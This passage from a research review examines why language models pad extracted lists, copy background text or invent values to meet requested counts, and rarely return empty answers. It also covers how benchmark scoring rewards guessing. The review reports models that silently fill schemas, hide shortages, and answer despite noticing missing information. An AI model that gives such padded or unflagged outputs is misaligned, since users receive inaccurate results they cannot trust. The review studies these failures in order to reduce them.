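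Even without the "25", the largest Pythia models still invented about six facts per list. The Pythia models never declined to answer when asked for lists about made-up people, such as the works of a nonexistent manga artist. When Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to include only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all of them invented more than before. These models date from 2024 or earlier and were given no document, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they suggest that models tend to keep a list going even before any training to follow instructions.

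*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026; not the Yang who built DEPTH) gave closed models 123 passages by learners of English and asked them to list the grammatical errors. Each passage had three to seven errors. Some prompts stated a specific number of errors, which was sometimes two too high or two too low.

When the stated number increased by four, from low to high, the number of errors reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by 3.28 to 3.74. These models repeated the high number exactly in 93–100% of their outputs. The numbers reported by the two Gemini models changed by only 0.21 and 0.14. But the Gemini models reported too few errors whatever the prompt, so they may tend to produce short lists rather than be good at ignoring a false count.

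One passage contained four errors. When the prompt stated no count, GPT-4o reported only one, the word "theirselves". When the prompt claimed that there were six errors, it reported the same one and added five more, none of which was among the other three real errors. One was an article that the passage didn't need, and four were spaces before commas and full stops. Yang describes these spaces as nonexistent, but they may have been in the input. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the same kind of spacing error in a different passage when no count was stated, and researchers often store texts of this sort with a space before each punctuation mark. If they were in the input, GPT-4o padded its list with trivial errors instead of inventing them.

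A false count could also shorten a list. GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many when the prompt gave no count, but exactly two too many when the stated count was two too high. Counts in prose similarly shortened the long lists in Barali and Paudel's experiment.

Two of Yang's prompts come close to the missing test of presupposition. One asked whether the text had any errors and requested a list if it did, while the other stated that the text contained errors. Stating this clearly raised the average error count for only two of the six models, by about 0.6 errors, which suggests a small effect compared with specifying a number. But every passage did contain errors, so the comparison can't show whether the presupposition produces false positives in error-free text.

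### How much of this is obedience

A model that returns three entries when the schema asks for three is following an instruction. Barali and Paudel accept that this is part of the explanation, but they answer with three controls. Showing a maximum hardly changed the share of lists that were too long, so the mere presence of a number in the schema is not the cause. Setting a minimum did not lengthen lists when the document already held enough items. Seven of the eight models also returned shorter lists when the prompt said that fewer entries were acceptable.

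These controls show that the minimum causes the padding, but they don't rule out that the model is following an instruction. An obedient model would also be unaffected by a minimum that the document already meets, and would pad less when the prompt relaxes the minimum. Yang's design has the same limitation. Yang acknowledges that the models may be following an instruction, imitating a number or, like people in psychological experiments, failing to move far enough from a number they have just seen.

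Obedience to the stated length doesn't explain all of the results. With the N/A option, a list of true items followed by "N/A" would have satisfied both the instruction and the schema, but 51.0% of lists were still too long. "Up to three" increased padding even though one entry satisfies it. About a third of the outputs for empty documents contained an entry even though the prompt didn't require one. These entries can't be compliance with a count, though some are ordinary misjudgements rather than the result of a tendency to return something.

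The models' failure to report the shortage is also hard to excuse as obedience. When they were shown a minimum, only 5.6% of outputs indicated, with a placeholder or a note, that the list was short. Models handle other contradictory requests similarly. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models writing tasks with incompatible requirements, such as exactly five sentences and at least ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at detecting such conflicts when asked to look for them, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases when given the task itself. GPT-4o wrote a response without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of the cases with one or two conflicts. Those contradictions were visible in the instructions alone, whereas a conflict with a list minimum appears only after the model has read the document.

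Models may also fill a schema that asks for three entries, even when the document has fewer, because the request looks ordinary. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of 270 programming requests that no code can satisfy, found that models answered 54% of the time with code that had no basis and refused 31% of the time. They tended to refuse requests that looked suspicious and to comply with those that looked ordinary.

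How far this applies to closed models is uncertain, because the main study included none. Barali and Paudel excluded Claude models because one had helped prepare the answer lists. The other evidence is mixed. The GPT and Claude models in Yang's experiment followed a stated number closely, but Usman's GPT-5.5 rarely made up complaints to reach a list's minimum length. Six of the eight conditions need no control over the decoder, so anyone with access to a commercial model could run them.

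## What the wrong answers consist of

Barali and Paudel found that most of the extra entries in padded lists came from the document itself. They used a program to compare each entry with the document and with the list of true items. It labelled an extra entry *copied filler* if the document contained the same or nearly the same text, and *invented filler* otherwise. A third label, *split item*, covers cases such as a line of dialogue that a model returned as two entries. The table covers documents with fewer items than the three or five that the prompt or schema asked for.

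| Condition | Extra entries | Copied filler | Invented filler | Split items | Found word for word in the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 18,109 | 64.6% | 29.8% | 5.5% | 46.5% |
| Shown minimum | 22,665 | 62.9% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 46.6% |
| "Fewer is fine" | 13,343 | 72.0% | 21.6% | 6.3% | 56.5% |
| Enforced minimum | 26,193 | 79.6% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 65.6% |
| N/A option | 15,198 | 82.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 67.6% |

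The figures for invented filler are the least certain. When Barali and Paudel labelled 400 entries by hand, they agreed with 85% of the program's "copied" labels but only 69% of its "invented" ones. Correcting for this lowers the invented share when a minimum is shown from 29.5% to 23.4%.

One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, may have produced many of the invented entries. When the minimum was shown, it returned an average of 9.6 surplus entries per list, about 40% of the surplus from all eight models. Enforcing the minimum halved its surplus, and the total number of invented entries fell from about 6,700 to 2,600, even though far more lists were too long. The drop would make sense if Qwen3.5-2B had invented many of its surplus entries, but the published labels aren't broken down by model. Among the hosted models, most of which are much larger, only 5.6% of the surplus entries were invented.

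### What a source check lets through

A common safeguard is a source check, in which a program confirms that each returned value occurs in the input. This check can't detect filler copied from the input, as one of Barali and Paudel's job ads shows. They asked Olmo 3.1 32B for the skills and duties in the ad and told it to leave out tools and technologies. The ad contained only one skill or duty, "running with a full stack development", but the schema asked for at least five. Olmo returned "running full stack development" and four technologies copied from the ad, "Java", "Python", "React JS" and "Redux".

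The last four pass the check because they appear in the ad. The check only matches text, so it can't distinguish a tool from a skill. The one correct entry would probably fail because Olmo left out the words "with a".

When the model was shown a minimum number of entries, 46.6% of all extra entries passed an exact source check. The check removed nearly all the invented filler, including all 99 entries that Barali and Paudel had labelled as invented, but it also rejected 19.4% of the correct entries. By a rough estimate from their figures, it would raise the share of correct entries in the output from 35% to only about 48%. It works especially badly when the answer is a summary instead of a quotation, as with action items from meetings.

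Detecting copied filler requires checking whether the text presents the value as an instance of what the user asked for. A string search can't determine this, and some models can't do so reliably either.

### Background mentions in threat reports

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) covers 315 reports about cyberattacks. The models had to list the groups behind each attack, the software vulnerabilities involved (which have standard identifiers) and the techniques used. On the test reports, two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, found 81–98% of the entries in the gold labels, but their precision was 6–34%. GLM returned an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per report, while the gold labels list at most two. The more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol was no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 5.7%.

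Nearly all of these wrong answers came from the report itself. For vulnerabilities, 99.7–99.8% of the false positives appeared somewhere in the report. Qian then had two other language models label a sample of 360 returned entries of all three kinds, with a third model settling disagreements. After weighting the sample to represent the full output, Qian estimated that 65.6% of the false positives were background mentions, such as a vulnerability the report discusses but that played no part in the attack. Another 19.9% were relevant to the attack but missing from the gold labels, and only 1.2% had no support in the report.

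These shares are slightly too low because entries that match the gold labels make up 12.7% of the sample's weighted total. Without those entries, the shares are about 75%, 23% and 1.4%. No person checked the labels assigned by the two labelling models, but the models agreed fairly well with each other (a kappa of 0.79, excluding borderline cases).

A background mention is harder to recognise as filler than "SUB TOTAL" in a list of purchases, because it is the right type of item but belongs to a different event. To test how often models extract such mentions, Qian inserted a sentence about a fake vulnerability into 45 reports. When the sentence tied the vulnerability to the attack, DeepSeek included it 95.6% of the time and GLM always did. When the sentence said the vulnerability was unrelated to the case, the rates fell to 26.7% and 4.5%. Both models therefore took the context into account,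 but real background mentions seldom come with such an explicit warning.

Qian also asked the two low-cost models to check whether the entries they had returned were related to the attack. DeepSeek answered yes for 93.3% of the correct entries and 92.5% of the false positives that appeared in the report. It could hardly tell the two apart, which points to poor sensitivity. GLM answered yes for 87.1% of the correct entries but only 50.1% of such false positives. It had returned many entries that it rejected when asked to check them, which is closer to a non-empty-output tendency. The same kind of error therefore seems to have different causes in different models.

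Capping the list at three items raised DeepSeek's precision on vulnerabilities from 0.060 to 0.381 but barely changed its macro F1 (0.219 to 0.226), an average that keeps a few long lists from dominating the score. This would happen if a few reports that mention dozens of vulnerabilities had supplied most of the wrong entries. The cap shortens those lists but doesn't help the model choose the right vulnerability. Barali and Paudel's "up to" prompts similarly reduced the number of wrong entries but made more lists too long.

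### Implied facts and familiar answers

Some copied filler seems to come from what a model expects to find. In *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)*, Rathore, Ray and Kumar (2025) tested six models on 1,530 sentences about making zeolites, porous minerals used as industrial catalysts. The models had to extract each step and its details, such as temperature and duration. They were prompted to extract only what the sentence states, the same rule the annotators had followed.

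Rathore and colleagues report that the models often returned implied information that the annotators had deliberately left out. One sentence describes samples that were dispersed in a solution "and then stirred at 500 rpm". It gives no duration, but a model returned "then" as one. Rathore and colleagues suggest that models fill such gaps with prior knowledge of typical experiments. That may be true in other cases, but "then" isn't a plausible stirring time, so here the model seems more likely to have taken the nearest word related to time.

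They don't report how often this happened. But without worked examples, all six models had lower precision than recall on the types of detail, so the models returned more details than the annotators had marked. Adding two or three examples to the prompt raised the precision of Gemma 3 12B from 57% to 73%.

Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) found a measurable effect of prior knowledge in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*. They fine-tuned T5-XL, an older Google model, to answer questions from a passage. ChatGPT then wrote passages that discuss a question and mention its real answer without connecting the two. For the question of who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, such a passage might praise the performance without naming the actor, then describe Jack Gleeson walking through Dublin. Gleeson did play Joffrey, but the correct output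 is empty because the passage doesn't include that fact.

| Output | Passage mentions the real answer | Passage mentions a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The name placed in the passage | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| Something else from the passage | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| An answer not in the passage | 26.5% | 35.8% |
| Empty answer | 0.4% | 0.8% |

For the second column, they replaced the real answer with another of the same type, such as a different person. The model then picked the name about 10 percentage points less often, so familiarity does make the model more likely to pick an answer. But it still picked the substitute 60.2% of the time, so most of the effect doesn't depend on familiarity, and a name of the right type in a passage on the right topic was usually enough.

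The model is old and the passages are artificial, so the percentages won't carry over to current models. The familiar answers are still worth watching for because they are especially hard to catch. Each one appears in the text, so it passes a source check, and it is true, so it also passes a comparison with outside sources, even though the document doesn't support it.

### False positives that may be correct

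Some apparent filler may be real items that the annotators missed. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) raised this possibility in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* after sorting GPT-4's errors by hand. They separated text that was in the input but not annotated from text that wasn't in the input. The last column is calculated from their counts and leaves out GPT-4's omissions.

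| Task | Unannotated text, share of all errors | Text absent from the input, share of all errors | Unannotated text, share of wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in laptop reviews | 48.5% | 1.6% | 71% |
| Names | 11.7% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Related pairs | 33.9% | 4.3% | 81% |
| Words that signal an event | 38.7% | 0.0% | 81% |

GPT-4 rarely invented anything, even in early 2024. When extracting names, it mostly chose the wrong category or included too many or too few words. In the other three tasks, most of the wrong entries were text that the annotators hadn't labeled. Han and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the quality of the labels, but the unlabeled text could just as well be filler that the model copied, and they don't report how many of these entries were correct.

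Barali and Paudel labelled 400 entries by hand and found only five true items that were missing from the answer lists. The program had already matched 134 of the 400 to a true item, so the fairer figure is five out of the remaining 266, or about 2%. For these lists, annotators' omissions explain very little of the padding.

However, they had cleaned the lists first. The cleaning raised the number of items in 59 of the 558 documents and lowered it in 76. So the original annotations missed items in about one document in ten, at least under the new counting rules, and benchmarks that use uncleaned labels probably have similar gaps. These gaps inflate a false-positive rate but largely cancel out when a study compares two prompts on the same documents. Showing a minimum increased the share of overlong lists by 19.3 points with the original counts and 20.9 points with the cleaned lists.

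In Qian's reports, roughly 23% of the false positives were relevant to the attack but missing from the gold labels, mostly because the labels cover only the main entities in each attack. When Qian changed the prompt to ask for the main entities, macro F1 for the attacking groups rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for DeepSeek and from 0.64 to 0.80 for GLM. The scores for vulnerabilities rose by less than 0.02. Some of the models' errors with groups were therefore reasonable answers to an unclear prompt, but most of the errors with vulnerabilities were not.

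Dwivedi and Soni's audit of product labels doesn't settle the question, because the 23.2% of apparent errors that they attribute to the labels are all cases where the label and the model both gave a value, such as "Cotton" and "100% cotton". They read 50 of these answers and found them all correct, which supports their point about wording but isn't evidence about empty labels. To find the annotators' omissions, someone would have to check the product pages for the values that models returned when the label was empty.

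### When models copy and when they invent

Models mostly copied from the text when it contained something similar to the requested item. The threat reports are full of vulnerabilities and group names, and only about 1% of the false positives had no support in the reports. Usman's social-media posts came without replies, so the models had no reaction to copy and invented one. Requests for tool calls are short and contain few values. With reasoning off, Nemotron 74B invented a value for the missing argument about twice as often as it copied one.

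Both patterns also appear in Barali and Paudel's experiment. The job ad named plenty of tools, and Olmo copied four of them. In a medical case report, the patient had received three drugs, but the schema required at least five. Ministral 3 14B listed the three and added a contrast agent and a sedative, each marked "(if applicable)". The two additions are guesses at what such a patient would probably have been given.

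The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the studies used different models and tasks. The amount of similar text can't be the only factor, since the hosted models invented far less than the smaller ones on the same documents. Nobody seems to have removed the similar text from a document to see whether the same model would then invent a value or return an empty answer. If the explanation is right, a source check should work well for forms filled in from short inputs, but it will miss most of the filler in long documents, where there is more to copy and a person is less likely to notice the mistake.

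## What training rewards and what its examples leave out

Similar text in a document may explain which filler a model returns, but not why it returns anything at all. Training could explain that in two ways. The tuning examples may seldom include a request whose right answer is empty, so models are rarely trained to give one. Or the scoring may favour guessing, because a lucky guess earns a point and saying that nothing is there earns none. The experiments on examples tested extraction, but those on scoring tested question answering, where a question may be unanswerable for reasons other than information missing from a document.

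### Examples that always have an answer

The clearest evidence about examples comes from *named entity recognition*, the task of finding every mention of a given type, such as people or drugs, in a passage. In *UniversalNER*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to list the entities in 50,000 English passages and name each one's type. After filtering, the lists covered 13,020 types. Zhou and colleagues turned each type on a passage's list into a question, such as "What describes person in the text?", with the listed entities as the answer.

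Every question made this way has an answer, because each starts from something ChatGPT found. Users may also ask for types that a passage lacks, so Zhou and colleagues added questions about absent types, with an empty list as the correct output. They then tuned versions of the openly available LLaMA 7B with and without these questions. The table gives F1 scores on datasets not used in training.

| Absent types in the training data | Films | AI | Politics | Average of seven datasets |
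|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 25.1 | 48.9 | 31.5 |
| Chosen with equal probability | 42.5 | 42.5 | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| Chosen in proportion to frequency | 42.4 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 53.4 |

ChatGPT, which supplied the model's training answers, averaged 47.5 on these datasets. The model tuned without absent types did far worse than ChatGPT, and the best version did better. Zhou and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate or split F1 into precision and recall, so the gain may include other improvements. But a question about an absent type has nothing to extract, so the main thing a model can learn from it is when to return an empty list.

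Choosing absent types by frequency also worked better than giving every type an equal chance. The most common 1% of types account for 74% of the entities, so with equal chances most absent types will be rare ones such as "immune response", while common types such as "person" will almost always have an answer. A model could then learn to decide from the type's name alone whether to return something. Choosing by frequency removes this shortcut, which may be why it worked better, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

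*WhisperNER* (Ayache, Pirchi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit for speech. Its model transcribes a recording and marks entities of the types listed in its prompt. Ayache and colleagues varied how many of the types in the training prompts were absent from the recording, and F1 was highest when about two thirds were absent. In another comparison, F1 was 20.2 when they picked absent types individually at random and 25.8 when they took the whole set of types from another recording. They attribute the gain to the types in a set belonging together, but the reason may be the same as in UniversalNER, because a set taken from a real recording contains common types more often.

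WhisperNER also has a setting that works like the threshold in Tekin's clause finder. The model outputs a token before each entity, and a user can make that token more or less likely during generation without retraining the model. Making it less likely raises precision and lowers recall. A developer with access to a model's token probabilities could in principle adjust the token that begins a null in the same way.

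A third study, *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), uses "negative instances" to mean the words in a passage that aren't entities, rather than entity types that the passage lacks. The researchers tuned Flan-T5-large on 10,000 of the UniversalNER examples. When the model had to reproduce the whole sentence and label every word, including the non-entities, F1 rose from 59.0 to 61.8. The largest reduction in errors was in entities given the wrong type. Ding and colleagues did not separately count ordinary words that the model returned as entities, so this result provides little evidence about empty answers.

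These are all specialised extractors, and it isn't clear how far the explanation extends to general-purpose models. The largest public instruction-tuning collection contains little relation extraction, with or without empty answers. The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their tuning data, so outsiders can't count the empty answers in it. In Usman's work, GPT-5.5 chose the null option every time a form offered one, so its training can't have left it unable to give an empty answer.

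### Why guessing scores well

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains guessing by the way benchmarks score it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

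To remedy this, they propose penalising wrong answers. Suppose an extraction test gives one point for a correct value, nothing for an empty answer, and minus t points for a wrong value.

1. Returning a value earns p − (1 − p)t points on average.
2. An empty answer earns 0.
3. Returning a value therefore pays only if p − (1 − p)t > 0, which rearranges to p > t/(1 + t).

With no penalty, any guess pays. A penalty of 1 means that a value pays only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 raises this to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses t for the confidence threshold instead, and misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

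Kalai and colleagues argue that models that guess tend to win out because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and final models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy. When the prompt stated how the test would score abstentions and errors, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

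The 2026 version also tests a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers for all four, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The result supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution, but the experiment involved no training, so it can't show how much of any model's guessing comes from those scores.

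Both versions also contain a proof about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It implies that a model at this stage will make up facts such as birthdays at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data. This matters little for extraction, because all the evidence is in the input.

### When the empty answer can be correct

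The scoring argument fits extraction badly in one respect, because null is the right answer for some inputs, such as the budget email, whereas "I don't know" is never the right answer to a question about somebody's birthday. If a test includes such emails and compares outputs with the gold label, null gets full marks for them.

Suppose a model's evidence gives a 90% chance that the email sets no deadline, a 5% chance that the deadline is 3 March, and a 5% chance that it is some other date. Whether the better output is an empty answer or 3 March depends on how answers are scored.

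| Scoring rule | Average score for "3 March" | Average score for null |
|---|---|---|
| Null never earns anything | 0.05 | 0 |
| A correct null earns one point | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| A correct null earns one point and a wrong value costs one | −0.90 | 0.90 |

More generally, let a be the probability that the item is absent. When a correct null earns a point, returning a value has the higher expected score only if p > (a + t)/(1 + t). Without a penalty, this reduces to p > a, so the value must be more likely to be right than the item is to be absent. Plain accuracy therefore already discourages filler if the test includes inputs where the item is absent and gives credit for empty answers.

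The original argument applies when a test leaves those inputs out of its scoring, as Hart and Bergamaschi's did with real pathology reports.

Many extraction benchmarks use F1, which falls between the two cases. A correct empty answer adds nothing to F1, but a false value lowers precision. F1 equals 2C/(R + T), where C is the number of correct values returned, R is the total number returned, and T is the number of true values in the test. Returning one more value adds 1 to R and, with probability p, adds 1 to C. On average, this raises the score whenever p is greater than C/(R + T), which is half the current F1. An extractor with an F1 of 60% gains from any value that is more than 30% likely to be right, and one with an F1 of 30% gains from any value above 15%. F1 therefore penalises guesses that are very unlikely to be right but still rewards many values that are probably wrong, especially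 from weak extractors.

Some scoring scripts give credit for empty answers under F1, which some researchers consider a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that the scoring script for InstructUIE, an earlier extraction system, inserted a placeholder entity called "NONE" for passages without entities and counted it in the score. They called this a critical bug and recalculated the results.

The ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined cover subjects such as mathematics, science questions and programming, but none tests extraction. If scoring explains filler in extraction, it is probably because models acquire a habit of answering on other tasks. Experiments on reasoning models offer some evidence that such habits carry over from one task to another.

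### Reasoning training

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. If every problem has a solution, an empty answer never earns a reward, so this kind of training is a natural place to look for the effect of scoring.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 models declined to give a definite answer, using 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A small language model judged the responses and was right 88% of the time on a sample labelled by people. Models with reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. These reasoning models often supplied the missing information themselves and gave a firm answer even when their reasoning had expressed uncertainty. Allowing longer reasoning made answers more accurate but generally reduced abstention further.

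The 24% figure comes from only two reasoning models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek R1 built on Llama 70B, both from early 2025. But Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, lowered abstention. Training as a whole raised abstention, except on questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, which are the ones most like an absent-item input.

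Two of the benchmark's 20 datasets, SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER, ask questions about a supplied text that may not contain the answer. Most of the benchmark is further from extraction, with questions about moral dilemmas, false premises and facts that have changed. The 24% is an average over this broader mix, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate for extraction.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to six model families. The prompt told the models that information might be missing and to abstain if it was, which gave them the equivalent of a null option. The reasoning versions did better at answering than at abstaining, whereas the ordinary instruction-tuned versions did better at abstaining, mainly in four of the six families. Reasoning training could have caused some of this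 difference by improving the answers. However, the reasoning models typically noted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on, so a failure to notice it is unlikely to be the main problem.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Its benchmark has 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, including 300 about features added after the date of the documents the models could search. One of those 300 is how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, answered that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would provide 0 points. The correct figure, from later documentation, is 4.

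Without retrieved documents, reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention for eight of 13 models and raised it for none. With documents, the case closer to extraction, the effect varied by model. Many of the lost abstentions became denials like Qwen's, and the result changes if those denials count as abstentions. In extraction, "the document mentions no such item" is a correct empty answer, so switching from "I don't know" to "there isn't one" would often be harmless.

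Reasoning also has mixed effects in extraction: models pad lists more but invent fewer arguments in tool calls. Reasoning training seems able to strengthen a model's tendency to answer, but whether the model follows that tendency depends on the request.

### Rewarding abstention

If scoring causes models to guess, rewarding abstention should make them guess less. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests this most directly, by varying the reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. This is good evidence that rewards can set how readily a model answers, though only in question answering.

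Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. One reward gave credit only for the right outcome, whether an answer or an abstention. Another, called SURE, also penalized reasoning that continued after the model had noted the missing information. Both rewards increased abstention. SURE raised abstention on unanswerable questions by about 15 to 18 percentage points (the abstract and results section give different figures) and lowered the accuracy of answers to answerable questions by about 3 points. The simpler reward lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

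That training added unanswerable questions and credit for abstaining at the same time, so its effects can't be attributed to one explanation or the other. The same is true of the relation extractor DEPTH, which learned from unrelated pairs through reinforcement learning. In practice, a developer has to change both the examples and the reward, because a correct empty answer can't earn a reward unless the training data include inputs whose correct answer is empty.

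Other models trained to abstain declined many more answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had tuned to abstain, giving each model five retrieved passages per question. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions, and a tuned version, Trust-Align 3B, did so on 89.3%. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the questions that the passages did answer. In extraction, these results would correspond to a false-positive rate of about 11% and a miss rate of about 56%.

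The other two tuned models also abstained more and attempted fewer answerable questions. One was Abstain-R1, which Liang, Zhai and Kang (*Abstain-R1*, 2026) had trained with a reward for abstaining and for saying what information was missing. In their own tests, it kept its strong performance on answerable questions. On the Minecraft questions, all three tuned models were on or near the best trade-off that untuned models had reached. The tuning had mainly changed their response bias, with little sign of greater sensitivity.

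### One problem and ten updates

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, obtained a large increase in abstention with just one training problem. The task is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is never given.

Li and Gu gave the same problem to two copies of a Qwen3 reasoning model. The first copy also received a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. The second copy received only the problem and wrote 32 attempts at it. Training then moved the second copy's probability for each next token closer to the instructed copy's. Li and Gu repeated this ten times, without telling the model the right answer or that the problem was unanswerable.

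The test used 744 other questions in mathematics, history and science, 404 of them unanswerable. The trained models received no instruction about abstaining.

| Model | Condition | Abstains when unanswerable | Answers correctly when answerable | Abstains when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 53.5% | 84.7% | 0.3% |
| | With the instruction | 69.6% | 82.6% | 0.6% |
| | After ten updates | 64.1% | 83.8% | 0.3% |
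| Qwen3-4B | Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| | With the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| | After ten updates | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| | With the instruction | 78.7% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| | After ten updates | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |

The instruction alone produced about 70% of the improvement in the 4B model. This fits the finding from padded lists that models used a null option much more readily when told to. Training added to the effect in the two larger models, but the smallest model did better with the instruction.

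A control experiment showed that the effect of training depended on the missing information. Li and Gu trained the 4B model on the same problem with only the sentence giving the initial rate restored, and it abstained on 45.8% of the unanswerable questions, about the same as the original model. Training on five short problems with no mathematical content, each missing some necessary information, raised abstention to 76.7% on average. The model therefore hadn't simply learned to abstain on problems that looked like the payphone question.

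This result counts against a simple version of the missing-examples explanation. If the models had never learned to recognise a gap, training on one problem could hardly have taught them to do so in history and science. Before the training, the 4B model's reasoning explicitly mentioned a gap in nearly four fifths of the unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. After the training, that rate fell to 4.5%. Li and Gu also report that the training barely changed how well the model's internal activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. The training mostly changed what the model did after detecting a gap.

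UniversalNER needed a large number of examples with empty answers, but its base model had no instruction tuning and was learning the whole task from the new data, whereas the Qwen3 models could already abstain when told to. A few well-chosen examples may be enough to change the behaviour of a current general-purpose model, though none of these studies tried this for extraction.

Such training probably causes fewer wrong abstentions when the model can easily tell whether the information it needs is there. A missing phone rate is easy to spot once the model works through the problem, so the 4B model could abstain far more often and still wrongly abstain on only 3.2% of the answerable questions. In the Minecraft test, the retrieved passages were usually on the right topic whether or not they held the answer, and Trust-Align rejected more than half of the answerable questions. The models, tasks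 and training methods also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. But Li and Gu saw the same pattern within their own test, where wrong abstentions increased with further training on difficult science questions. On such questions, a gap in the model's knowledge can look like missing information in the question.

For extraction, this would mean that training a model to return null when an email has no deadline should cause few misses, because deadlines in emails are usually easy to find. DEPTH's many misses on computer-science abstracts suggest that relations between technical terms would be a harder case.

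## What models represent internally when the item is absent

Before Li and Gu trained a 4B model on the payphone problem, its reasoning mentioned the missing information in most of its wrong answers. Most extraction prompts produce no reasoning to read, so developers can't tell from a wrong value whether the model failed to detect the absence or detected it and answered anyway. A clearer null option should help much more in the second case.

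Researchers have looked for evidence in the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Much of this work uses questions about a short passage, which is close to extraction because a passage without the answer is much like an input without the item.

### Detecting absence from hidden states

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported the first evidence in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They tested Flan-T5 XXL, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they took the last layer's hidden state at the first output token and trained a *linear classifier* on 800 examples. It multiplies each number in that state by a learned weight, adds the results and predicts "unanswerable" if the total passes a threshold.

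The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models for detecting unanswerable questions. The last column gives the score, calculated from the sizes of the test sets, of a program that labels every question unanswerable.

| Dataset | Model's output, plain prompt | Model's output, prompt with hint | Linear classifier, plain prompt | Always "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3–46.3 | 85.4–92.3 | 82.8–90.4 | 66.7 |
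| Natural Questions | 5.7–21.8 | 83.9–85.6 | 85.5–87.3 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8–17.1 | 54.1–74.7 | 75.5–78.3 | 57.4 |

With the plain prompt, the models seldom responded that a passage lacked the answer, but the classifier often detected that it did. The models must therefore have answered many of the questions that the classifier correctly identified as unanswerable. The scores on Natural Questions are less impressive than they look, because 69% of its test questions were unanswerable.

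The hint gave the models a null option by telling them how to reply if the passage had no answer. On SQuAD 2.0, it raised the models' outputs to about the classifier's level, which suggests that the information was already available without the hint but had little effect on the outputs. The hint also lowered F1 on answerable questions by 8.3% on average, so response bias probably changed too.

A classifier trained on one dataset also worked on the others, though less well. Slobodkin and colleagues take this as evidence of a general signal, because the scores stayed well above those of a classifier that read only the first layer. But this comparison is weak, since every first-layer score in their main test was below those in the last column of the table.

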